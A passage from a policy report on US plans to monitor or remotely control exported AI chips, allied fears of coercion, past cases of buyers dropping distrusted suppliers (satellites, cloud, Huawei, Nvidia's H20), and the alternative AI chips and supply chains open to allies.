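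Software can do a cruder job. In 2021, gamers could not buy Nvidia's graphics cards because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Acting on its own, Nvidia combined workload detection and throttling in a new card, the RTX 3060, which tried to recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed roughly in half. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and by the following year miners had defeated it completely. A determined smuggler could probably defeat a software lock on an AI chip too. A hospital or ministry would be much less likely to try, so the lock would restrict honest owners more than smugglers.

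### Three scares about shut-off

Allies that worry about surveillance want to protect their secrets. Shut-off raises a separate fear that in a dispute, perhaps over trade or territory, the US government would threaten to stop the computers in an ally's hospitals and ministries unless the ally gave way. Three recent episodes have made that threat seem more real.

After the Trump administration paused military aid to Ukraine and restricted intelligence sharing in March 2025, European politicians and newspapers asked whether the United States could also disable the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly or have ordered. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the jet had a kill switch, Belgium's chief of defence said it was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. But the jets rely on American spare parts, software updates and data files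 that help them recognise enemy radar. Without these, they could still take off, but they would become less useful in combat, and fewer would be fit to fly over the following months.

In the second case, the United States imposed sanctions in February 2025 on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court itself and had been in touch with it throughout, but acknowledged that Khan had lost access. It is still not entirely clear who made the decision. Either way, an official in an allied country lost his work email because of an American political decision.

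The third and most recent row was about AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration moved to block foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. Anthropic abruptly suspended both models worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but European lawmakers had already drawn their conclusions. Christophe Grudler said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. Aura Salla objected to building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight.

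Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable on July 16 with arguments to use in reply. It said there was "no government 'magic button'" and that pausing narrow uses of a product, or asking for a 30-day test before its release, did not amount to a kill switch. It also told diplomats to describe attempts to build rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

People in allied countries lost access to the models after the administration simply instructed a company under its jurisdiction. The cable was probably right that there was no remote shut-off button, but it overlooked that the administration could cut off access without one.

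### Withholding something or switching it off

None of the three cases involved a hidden switch. Microsoft and Anthropic ran their services on computers they controlled, so they could cut someone off by changing an account. An AI chip in a Spanish public building is more like the fighter jet, because the owner has it and it keeps working after the seller stops cooperating.

If Washington ordered Nvidia to stop dealing with Spain, Spain would stop receiving new chips, spare parts, technical support and software updates. At an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, with no replacements, a data centre with 10,000 chips would still have about 7,700 running after five years. Missing security fixes could become a serious problem much sooner, perhaps within weeks if hackers found a bad flaw. The order would put real pressure on Spain, but Spain would have time to negotiate or look for help elsewhere.

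| Method of pressure | Does it need a mechanism in the chip? | How soon would an ally feel it? | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell new chips | No | Months to years | Yes |
| Withholding updates, support and spare parts | No | Weeks to years | Yes |
| Closing an account on an American company's cloud | No | Minutes | Yes |
| Declining to renew a chip's operating licence | Yes, openly built in | When the current licence runs out | Only as a proposal for AI chips |
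| Switching the chip off remotely | Yes, open or hidden | Seconds to minutes | Nvidia denies that its chips allow it |

Location checks would add little to the ways the United States can already coerce an ally. They might help Washington decide when to cut off supply, and a register would show which users that would hurt. But the United States could already refuse to sell Spain new chips without knowing where any of the old ones are. An ally that fears coercion has a good reason to avoid depending on one supplier, but a much weaker reason to oppose location checks. It should also worry more about government work that runs on an American company's cloud than about chips in its own buildings.

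### Which steps are likely?

Compulsory telemetry is the most likely next step, at least for neoclouds. The software is already on the machines, BIS has a reason to want usage figures, and neither Nvidia nor BIS would necessarily need Congress to act. It is much less likely where the only check is a ping, because someone would have to build and install a separate system to collect the data.

There is less reason to expect workload verification. Congress took it out of the bill, the technology is immature, and customers would hate it. The demand arose because BIS wants to know whether a customer is Chinese, and workload verification would not show that, since a Chinese carmaker's training run can look just like a German one's. Stricter checks on customers' identities would serve BIS better, though they would also be intrusive.

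Remote control of allies' chips seems unlikely in the next few years, because it would need new hardware to be reliable and would give every foreign buyer a reason to buy elsewhere. But it could be introduced without the earlier steps, since a location-based lock needs no telemetry or knowledge of workloads. Burga's draft regulation goes straight from checking a chip's location to slowing the chip down if it is in the wrong place. An ally negotiating over location checks should first ask what happens to a chip that fails one. A check that leads to an inspector's visit is still passive monitoring, but an ally that agrees to have the chip slowed down has already accepted remote control.

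## Do buyers leave suppliers they suspect of watching them?

Allies that distrust monitored chips can, at least in theory, buy from someone else, and American trade groups predict that many would. This is one of the groups' main arguments against the Chip Security Act. Nvidia only announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds at the end of November 2026, so there are no sales figures to test the prediction. The best available evidence comes from older disputes over satellites, cloud services, fighter jets, phone networks and one Nvidia chip made for China.

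### The prediction

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that buyers would leave. It argues that they would not need proof of spying to do so. If American chips came with built-in enforcement tools, buyers would start to see them as instruments of US policy, and foreign rivals could present themselves as neutral. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit even if their products are no better technically.

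TechNet expects governments to act as well, by restricting American hardware or demanding locally controlled alternatives. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, writing in DQIndia, predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". He calls allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded, so his argument is about what buyers would believe.

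*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues instead that a lack of location checks could drive buyers away, because BIS would have to either tolerate smuggling or restrict exports so broadly that foreign buyers turned to Chinese chips.

The trade groups that oppose the bill write almost entirely about the harm of being watched. They don't estimate how many sales would be lost or name a chip that allies would buy instead. These are serious omissions, because a buyer has reason to leave only if the harm it expects is greater than the cost of switching plus whatever it loses by using the substitute.

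CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or dropped purchases of the F-35, partly over American control of the jet's software. But Switzerland objected mainly to the price, and no European company sells a stealth fighter. Other allies ordered more F-35s. Denmark announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 additional jets, although President Trump had spent much of that year demanding Greenland, a Danish territory.

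### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. American companies helped investigate that accident and an earlier one, and members of Congress feared that their advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for weapons, from 1999. European manufacturers then needed the State Department's permission to export a satellite with American parts, and could no longer expect to launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket.

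In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, supposedly built without parts covered by those rules. The first launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. European engineers also redesigned a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, to use French components instead of American ones.

The US share of the satellite market fell, though the size of the drop depends on the measure. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), American companies earned 63% of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in 1996–98 and 42% in 2002–06. Their share of large communications satellites in geostationary orbit, a steadier part of the market, fell only from 72% to 62%. In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000), a trade group reported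 a steeper drop in the US share, from 75% to 45% in less than two years.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes that the rules caused most of this. The industry's statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Buyers must have ordered most of the satellites counted in 1999–2001 before the rules changed, yet the US share had already fallen to 52% in those years. The dot-com crash also bankrupted several of the American industry's big customers, such as Iridium and Globalstar. By 2013, with the rules still in force, the US share had recovered to 69%.

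The ITAR-free satellites were less of a threat than they had seemed. A State Department investigation found that the most successful model, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained controlled American parts, because some suppliers had neglected to get licences. By 2013 the manufacturer had given up the whole line.

Hoffner makes a good case that the rules did not cause a lasting collapse. But the recovery does not prove that they did no harm, because the US share might have been even higher without them, as Hoffner accepts. In the Air Force survey, American space companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of what they sold abroad. The companies had a reason to report large losses because they wanted looser rules, but the true figure is unlikely to be zero.

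Congress eventually allowed the administration to move commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's more flexible export rules, effective November 2014, but sales to China remained forbidden. Launching from China had been the main attraction of an ITAR-free satellite, so it is hard to learn much from what happened to the market afterwards.

The satellite case applies only partly to chip monitoring, because customers were complaining about licensing. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of applications, but took more than three months on average to approve an agreement to share technical information, and companies blamed most of their lost sales on such delays. A location check does not delay delivery, so the closer parallel is the licence that BIS has required since November 2026 for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. If location checks helped BIS approve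 those licences faster, the satellite case would be an argument for monitoring.

It does support Flynn on one point. "ITAR-free" worked as a label for several years even though it was untrue of the best-known product. A "tracking-free" label could work just as well, and buyers would find it hard to check.

### American cloud companies after 2013

After Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, analysts expected American internet companies to lose foreign customers. ITIF (2013), a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies could lose $22–35 billion in revenue by 2016. It assumed they would lose 10–20% of the foreign market, partly because 10% of foreign respondents in one survey said they had already cancelled a project with an American provider. In *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, the market research company Forrester put the possible loss at up to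 $180 billion, counting other IT services as well.

Forrester's later report, *PRISM's Business Impact*, cut the estimated loss to $47 billion over three years, about a quarter of the firm's first figure, and called the effect on the cloud market overblown. Fewer than a third of non-American companies had moved data away from their American suppliers. More than 90% of those surveyed had increased their use of encryption, which let them keep a supplier while hiding some data from it.

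A loss of $47 billion is still more than the top of ITIF's range, although it also covers outsourcing. ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015) argued that the damage would probably far exceed $35 billion because it had spread beyond the cloud. It listed many examples of lost business but gave no new total. All these figures are estimates of revenue that companies might otherwise have earned, so nobody can check them against accounts.

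The available accounts show fast growth. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 55% in 2016, to $12.2 billion, Digital Commerce 360 reports. That figure includes American customers, so it can't show that foreign ones stayed. The European market is a better test, though the data start late. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that European providers had 29% of their home market in 2017 and 15% in 2022. If distrust of American companies had given them an advantage, they lost it. With 29% of the market in 2024, they would have earned roughly €8.5 billion more that year.

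Synergy's explanation is scale. American companies were investing about €10 billion a quarter in European data centres, and no European rival could match them. A customer that wanted to leave would also have had to move its data and rewrite software that depended on the American company's services.

Distrust has grown again since Trump returned to office. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports that, by the sellers' own figures, demand has increased fivefold at Nextcloud, a German software company, and more than fourfold for the sovereign cloud services of T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts for European-run cloud services, worth up to €180 million over six years. That is at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of a market worth €61 billion in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together still have more than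 70% of that market.

### Two lost contracts

People who say surveillance costs American companies business often cite Brazil's choice of a new fighter jet. In December 2013, a few months after the news that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, Brazil gave Sweden's Saab a $4.5 billion contract for 36 jets. A Reuters report carried by VINnews describes Boeing as the front-runner until earlier that year. An anonymous Brazilian official said "the NSA problem ruined it for the Americans", while the defence minister attributed the choice to performance, cost and the transfer of technology to Brazil.

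There is evidence for the minister's explanation. Brazil's air force had ranked Saab's Gripen first almost four years earlier, according to AIN (2010), an aviation news service. At that time Saab was asking $6 billion for the jets, weapons and 30 years of maintenance, while Boeing was asking $7.7 billion. The spying may well have made it politically impossible for Rousseff to choose Boeing, as one analyst told the International Business Times UK (*Brazil Chose Saab Jet Fighter over Boeing 'because of Snowden Scandal'*). But giving up Boeing was easy for her because the Gripen was cheaper and her air force preferred it. The Gripen also has an American engine, so Brazil remained subject to US export controls.

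Germany's decision to drop the American telecoms company Verizon is a clearer case. Verizon ran part of the network that German ministries used to communicate between Berlin and Bonn. In June 2014 the interior ministry said it would end the contract the following year. Help Net Security's *Germany cancels Verizon's government contract due to spying fears* reports that the ministry's spokesman gave Verizon's apparent legal obligations to the NSA as one of the reasons. He also said the government wanted "to win back more technological sovereignty" (Benton Institute, *Germany Favors Deutsche Telekom to Replace Ousted Verizon*, 2014), but would not say whether it had evidence that Verizon had passed on any information.

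Germany could easily drop Verizon. The contract included an option to leave, and Deutsche Telekom already handled the government's most sensitive communications, according to Fox Business' *German Gov't Cancels Verizon Contract in Wake of U.S. Spying Row*. Germany kept using other American technology, including Microsoft's software, for which its ministries had no replacement that most of their staff would have accepted.

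### Huawei and 5G

The trade groups could use Huawei as an example more than they do. In the late 2010s it was the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment, and usually one of the cheapest. Several American allies nevertheless excluded it from their 5G networks because of what the Chinese government could make it do. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. American officials alleged that Huawei could secretly access networks, but no government has published proof that it used 5G equipment to spy for Beijing.

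Australia effectively banned Huawei in August 2018. Britain first tried to manage the risk. Since 2010 a centre in Banbury, paid for by Huawei and supervised by British officials, had examined the company's equipment and code. It found serious flaws, which the officials attributed to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state. In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of a network.

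Britain changed course six months later, after new US export rules cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers. British officials doubted they could vouch for equipment built with replacements. The government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected the ban and its earlier restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

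Other countries have also found removal slow and expensive. German operators agreed with the government in 2024 to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the networks by the end of 2029. In the United States, small operators needed about $5 billion to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 but did not provide the rest until 2024.

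This is the best evidence for the market-loss prediction. Allied governments accepted large costs because of a legal power they had not seen anyone use, and the United States has legal powers over Nvidia's data too. The British case also suggests that inspection may not settle such doubts, because officials had access to Huawei's code for ten years and this did not save the company's business.

But Huawei's customers could turn to Ericsson and Nokia, two European companies that already supplied many of the same operators. The United States was also pressing its allies to drop Huawei, and for most of them China was a potential adversary. Nvidia's customers would have to distrust the United States, which many of them rely on for their defence. Where governments were less worried about China, Huawei often kept its business. The main operators in the United Arab Emirates built their 5G networks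 with Huawei equipment, although they could have bought everything from Ericsson and Nokia.

Operators mostly wanted to keep Huawei. In Britain, BT and Vodafone warned against removing it too quickly. If the decision had been left to the companies, Huawei would probably have lost very little business.

### Nvidia's H20 in China

So far, only China has publicly objected that the United States might be watching through an AI chip. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act, and that American experts had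 revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already "mature".

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The regulator has not published evidence of such backdoors. CSIS is right that the episode shows such a dispute can start easily, since the bill was only two months old and had not passed either chamber.

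Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. But the fall began in April, when the Trump administration stopped the sales by requiring a licence, and Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter before the summons. The administration then relented, but the expected orders did not come. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China. Chinese officials had also been discouraging companies from buying the chip.

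Beijing had reasons to do this that were unrelated to backdoors. It has spent years trying to build its own chip industry, and a security scare is a convenient way to send customers to Huawei. Its later behaviour fits this explanation. When the United States allowed sales of the much faster H200 in January 2026, China reportedly approved some imports on condition that buyers also bought Chinese chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes this as a way to use American chips temporarily while domestic production grows. If Beijing truly believed the chips were being used to spy on it, it probably would not accept any of them.

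Chinese companies seem to have worried even less. Buyers who got Nvidia's chips from smugglers paid extra, had no warranty and took on some legal risk. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own computing power. This is plausible, but China already had plenty of reasons. The H20 dispute is therefore weak evidence of what Germany or Japan would do, though it does confirm that China will use any American tracking law in its sales pitch.

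### What the cases have in common

| Case | What buyers suspected or disliked | Available substitute | Cost of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites with American parts, 1999–2014 | Slow licences and no Chinese launches; spying was not the issue | European satellites | Several years of redesign | US share of revenue fell from 63% to 42%, then reached 69% in 2013 |
| American cloud companies since 2013 | Secret access to customers' data | Smaller European providers, or encryption | High, because customers had to move data and rewrite software | Some customers left, but three US companies have over 70% of the European market |
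| Brazil's fighter jets, 2013 | Spying on the president | The Gripen, which was cheaper and the air force's first choice | Low, because Brazil had not yet bought any of the jets | Boeing lost |
| Verizon's German government network, 2014 | Legal obligations to the NSA | Deutsche Telekom, already in use | Low | Verizon lost the contract |
| Huawei's 5G equipment, since 2018 | What Chinese law could compel | Ericsson and Nokia | Up to £2 billion and two to three years' delay in Britain | Several allies excluded Huawei; others kept it |
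| Nvidia's H20 in China, 2025 | Tracking and remote shut-off | Slower Chinese chips, in short supply | High for companies, but the government wanted them to switch | Legal sales nearly stopped; smuggling of other Nvidia chips continued |

Buyers left suppliers they suspected when they had a tolerable substitute. The strength of their suspicion was a much poorer predictor of whether they left. Snowden's documents gave Europeans better evidence against American cloud companies than they had against Huawei, but Europeans dropped Huawei more readily because Ericsson and Nokia could do the same job.

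Six cases are a small sample, and it is easy to call a substitute tolerable once somebody has chosen it. The Emirati operators had a substitute and still kept Huawei, so having one was not enough by itself. Whether a substitute is tolerable also depends on who decides. Officials in Beijing were willing to accept slower chips that Chinese companies were paying smugglers to avoid. Governments made the decision in the German, British and Chinese cases, and a government can bear costs that would ruin a private company.

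An ally would therefore be unlikely to abandon American chips all at once. A defence ministry that needs a few hundred chips for a sensitive project could accept slower ones from another supplier, much as Germany switched suppliers for one government network but kept its American office software. A neocloud that competes on speed and price could not accept slower chips. Like customers who encrypt their data, most buyers would probably first look for a way to keep the chips and limit what the monitoring reveals, for example by switching off telemetry.

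Sales in the first year or two would not answer the question either, because suspicion can also lead to funding for substitutes that do not exist yet. Alcatel took about three years to start marketing its ITAR-free satellites and another three to get one into orbit. If allied governments began funding their own AI chips in 2027 because of a monitoring law, Nvidia might not notice any lost orders until the 2030s.

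## Which AI chips could an ally buy or build instead?

An ally that wants a second supplier can choose from other American chips, Huawei's, and a few designs from South Korea, Japan and Europe. The choice affects who could monitor the chips or cut off their supply, and most options also mean slower chips, long waits or rewritten software.

The table compares six AI chips, using the designers' published figures. Peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is, because memory, software and the links between chips matter too.

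| Chip | Designer | Factory | Peak speed (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia (US) | TSMC, Taiwan | 4,500 | 192 |
| MI355X | AMD (US) | TSMC, Taiwan | 5,000 | 288 |
| Ironwood | Google (US) | TSMC, Taiwan | 4,600 | 192 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei (China) | SMIC, China | 1,000 | 144 |
| Rebel100 | Rebellions (South Korea) | Samsung, South Korea | 2,000 | 144 |
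| RNGD | FuriosaAI (South Korea) | TSMC, Taiwan | 512 | 48 |

### Other American chips

AMD's chips are the easiest substitute. By its published specifications, the MI355X is slightly faster than Nvidia's B200 and has 50% more memory. It is weaker in very large training runs, where thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 chips are linked closely enough to work almost as one, while a standard MI355X server links eight. AMD planned a 72-chip rack of its own for late 2026.

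Europe already has experience with AMD GPUs. LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland funded by a group of European countries, has nearly 12,000 of them. Researchers have used it to train language models, including some for Finnish.

AMD customers do not have to run Fleet Intelligence, because that requirement is Nvidia's policy. But AMD's chips need the same BIS licences, count towards the same limit on renting to Chinese companies, and would need the same location checks under the Chip Security Act. Buying from AMD therefore offers some benefit to a government that distrusts Nvidia, but very little if its concern is the US government.

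Google's Ironwood is about as fast as Nvidia's B200, and Amazon's Trainium chips are slower. Both companies mostly rent their chips out from their own data centres, where they could cut a customer off. An ally worried about sovereignty would therefore usually be better off owning Nvidia chips.

### Huawei

Huawei is the only large non-American supplier. Its chairman Eric Xu says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei's 950DT has less than a quarter of the peak speed of Nvidia's B200. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that each new generation will double the computing power of the last, which would bring the next generation roughly level with Nvidia's H200 from 2024. Huawei plans to launch the first version of that generation, the 960DT, in early 2027 and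 a second, the 960PR, in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

Huawei makes up for its slower chips by linking more of them together, and will soon link as many as 100,000 in one cluster. This can work well, but it takes more electricity and space. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, still relies largely on Nvidia's chips to train its models and uses Chinese chips more for running them.

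A foreign buyer would also struggle to get enough chips. The Straits Times reports that Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand in China and recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them at one site in Inner Mongolia. US controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC and from the latest South Korean and American memory, so it now designs its own memory. CSIS repeats an allegation that Huawei still obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

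Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but a buyer would risk a dispute with the US government. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using certain Ascend chips, even outside China, could break US export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology without permission. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips. She withdrew the statement the next day, and the trade ministry said the government was not involved in the project.

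China can withhold supplies too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plants in China. Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe but sends them to China for packaging, so European carmakers soon ran short. China relented within weeks, but an impact assessment for the new EU chip law, circulated by the Council of the European Union in June 2026, puts the lost output at about €5 billion.

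Huawei's chips would keep BIS and Nvidia from monitoring an ally's data centre, but the ally would then depend on the Chinese government, which most allies trust less than the US government. The chips make more sense as negotiating leverage for Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates than as a purchase for Germany or Japan.

### South Korea has chips in production

FuriosaAI, a company in Seoul, makes the best-documented alternative from an allied country. Its RNGD chip is for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*, a company announcement on Design & Reuse, forecasts production of 20,000 chips in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. Samsung SDS and LG already use the chip, and LG uses it for its EXAONE language models.

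Each RNGD has about a ninth of a B200's peak speed. By that measure, FuriosaAI's entire 2026 output of 20,000 chips equals about 2,300 B200s, a little over half of what Abu Dhabi's government cloud has.

Its rival Rebellions has a faster chip but has achieved less with it so far. The Rebel100's specifications roughly match the H200's, and the company planned to start shipping it in the second half of 2026, according to *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* (Wang, 2026). Rebellions has also announced two projects abroad, but both are plans rather than deliveries. *Rebellions targets 100-plus NPU racks as UK steps up chip spending* (Wang, 2026) describes a plan for more than 100 racks in Britain. A Tokyo data centre company, ai&, intends to start with a small batch and expand to more than 100 racks, according to *리벨리온, 日 ai&와 맞손…도쿄 데이터센터에 '리벨랙' 100대 이상 공급 추진*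 (권, 2026).

Chiang (2026) points out in *South Korean NPU startups face validation hurdle in push for global sales* that foreign buyers hesitate partly because these startups have little experience running their chips at scale. A hospital network, for example, would want to see a thousand of the chips work for a year before relying on them.

A Japanese or German buyer of FuriosaAI's chip would depend on South Korea instead of the United States for its design, support and updates. The South Korean government has a direct stake through a state fund, which put $280 million into FuriosaAI's latest round and was its largest investor. For most allies, though, South Korea is a much less worrying supplier than China, and it has shown no interest in monitoring the chips.

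### Japan and Europe have further to go

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, has designed MN-Core chips for years and uses them mainly in its own computers and cloud service. No reliable public figure exists for how many it has sold. Japan is investing more in Rapidus, a state-backed company building a factory in Hokkaido to make chips for other designers. Rapidus produced its first working test transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. Its process comes from IBM, so Japan would still depend on American technology.

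ServerNews' *SiPearl поставила первые образцы европейского серверного процессора Rhea1 для суперкомпьютера JUPITER* (2026) reports that the French company SiPearl delivered the first samples of its Rhea1 processor in September 2026. The samples are for JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, in Germany. But Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor, and JUPITER does its AI work on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

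Axelera, a Dutch company, sells AI chips that mostly go into cameras, robots and small servers. They cannot replace a B200 in a data centre. France's VSORA has designed a large inference chip whose specifications look competitive, but there is no public evidence that the company has shipped it in volume.

A well-designed AI chip may still sell poorly. Britain's Graphcore raised about $700 million and built a chip that many engineers admired, but the company's revenue was only $2.7 million in 2022. Japan's SoftBank bought the company in 2024.

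According to the impact assessment from the Council of the European Union, American vendors sold 96% of the AI chips bought in the EU in 2024. The EU has no factory that makes leading-edge chips for outside customers. Intel makes fairly advanced chips in Ireland, but only for itself. The lack of factories and the shortage of designers reinforce each other, because a factory needs a steady supply of European designs to cover its costs, and almost nobody in Europe designs such chips for mass production.

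### What EU legislation could change

The first EU Chips Act, adopted in 2023, was meant to help raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Europe's share is still below 10%, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), which describes the results as mixed. The act focused too much on building huge factories and too little on design, packaging and finding customers.

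The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed in June 2026 as a replacement, tries to correct this. It gives top priority to a plant that would make and package leading-edge chips, including AI chips. It would also let public bodies consider security of supply as well as price when they buy chips for essential services. This could give a European designer its first reliable customers, which Graphcore never had enough of.

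The plant could begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033, and volume production would come later. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on the law. The Commission gave no indication of the budget when it published the proposal, according to Science|Business.

Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reports that some money for chip design is already available under the existing act. European companies earn less than 1% of global revenue in this part of the industry. CSIS estimates that designing one leading-edge AI chip costs more than $500 million, or more than $700 million for the newest manufacturing processes, so the whole €525 million would pay for about one such chip. The money would probably do more good spread over smaller projects, but these would not produce a rival to Nvidia.

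### The supply chain under every design

Suppose a company in Paris designs an AI chip and wants 10,000 of them.

1. Its engineers lay out the chip with software from Synopsys or Cadence, both American, or from Siemens, whose chip-design business is German-owned but grew out of an American company.
2. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan. It uses lithography machines from ASML of the Netherlands, which print the circuit patterns, and other equipment from American and Japanese companies.
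3. SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea, or Micron in the United States, supplies high-bandwidth memory. This is memory stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor, so that data can reach it quickly.
4. TSMC, or another specialist, joins the processor and memory in one package.

The French company would own the design, but it would need help from several other countries to produce finished chips. In 2023, Taiwan had 77% of the world's contract-manufacturing capacity for advanced chips and South Korea had the other 23%, according to the impact assessment from the Council of the European Union. A new leading-edge factory can cost $20–30 billion.

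The Paris company would also compete with Nvidia for space in TSMC's factories and for South Korean memory. When either is scarce, Nvidia can place larger orders and pay further ahead. A war or blockade around Taiwan would stop production of both the French chip and the American one. Rebellions is better protected than most because Samsung makes its chips in South Korea.

Washington has already used chip design software as leverage. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers to stop selling to China, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. No ally has faced a similar restriction, but French and Japanese chip designers rely on the same software.

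### Why an allied chip can still fall under US rules

The foreign direct product rule applies even to chips that allies design themselves, because every leading-edge factory uses American equipment. Chips fall outside the rule mainly because they are too slow to count as advanced.

The main threshold is 4,800 TPP, BIS's unit of computing power. By Rebellions' own figures, the Rebel100 scores about 16,000. Koreans designed the chip and Samsung made it in South Korea, but the company would apparently need a BIS licence to sell it to Singapore, even if no American took part in the sale. It can sell the chip to an ordinary customer in Britain or Japan without a licence.

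FuriosaAI's RNGD scores about 4,100, just under the main threshold, but it probably exceeds BIS's lower threshold for chips that fit a lot of computing into a small area.

Chip factories must also presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip if BIS has not approved or authorised its designer. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule narrowed the ways of overcoming that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A foreign product with only a small share of American parts normally falls outside US export law, but the rule on renting to Chinese companies has no minimum for American content. It would cover a European server with one controlled American chip, however little of the server's value that chip made up.

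The Chip Security Act might also reach chips from allied countries. If the final text covers every advanced chip under US export law, a Korean or French chip could need a location check when it crosses a border. The Commerce Department would have more trouble enforcing this against a Korean designer than against Nvidia, but it could pressure the designer through its software suppliers and factory.

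Buying an allied chip therefore frees a country from Nvidia's monitoring and from an American company's control over updates, but not from American law.

### What allies could withhold in return

Nvidia depends on the same Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch suppliers, which gives those allies some leverage. Japan also has a strong position in the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography and the machines that apply them.

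One ally has used this kind of leverage against another. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals that its chip and display makers needed. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, South Korea paid to develop local suppliers, and relations between the two governments suffered for years. Japan removed the controls in 2023. The case suggests that withholding a critical input alarms a partner and encourages it to find another source, but is a poor way to make it give in.

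Using it against the United States would be even harder. ASML gets the light source for its most advanced machines from its own subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring new equipment into their factories in China, and they would lose some of their best customers if they stopped selling memory to American companies. Taiwan relies on American weapons.

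Bargaining would be a safer way for allies to use their position. The Dutch government could agree to the tighter limits on chipmaking equipment proposed in the MATCH Act in return for a written US promise never to subject chips in the Netherlands to anything beyond a location check. Washington would give up little, and neither side would have to threaten to stop production.

Some allies have far more leverage than others. Spain and Singapore have nothing comparable to ASML. The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, so a German or Polish minister can use that leverage only by persuading the Dutch to help.

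### CUDA

A buyer that finds another chip still has to make its software run on that chip. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2007, and programmers have built software on it since. Nvidia's licence does not allow other companies to run CUDA on their own chips.

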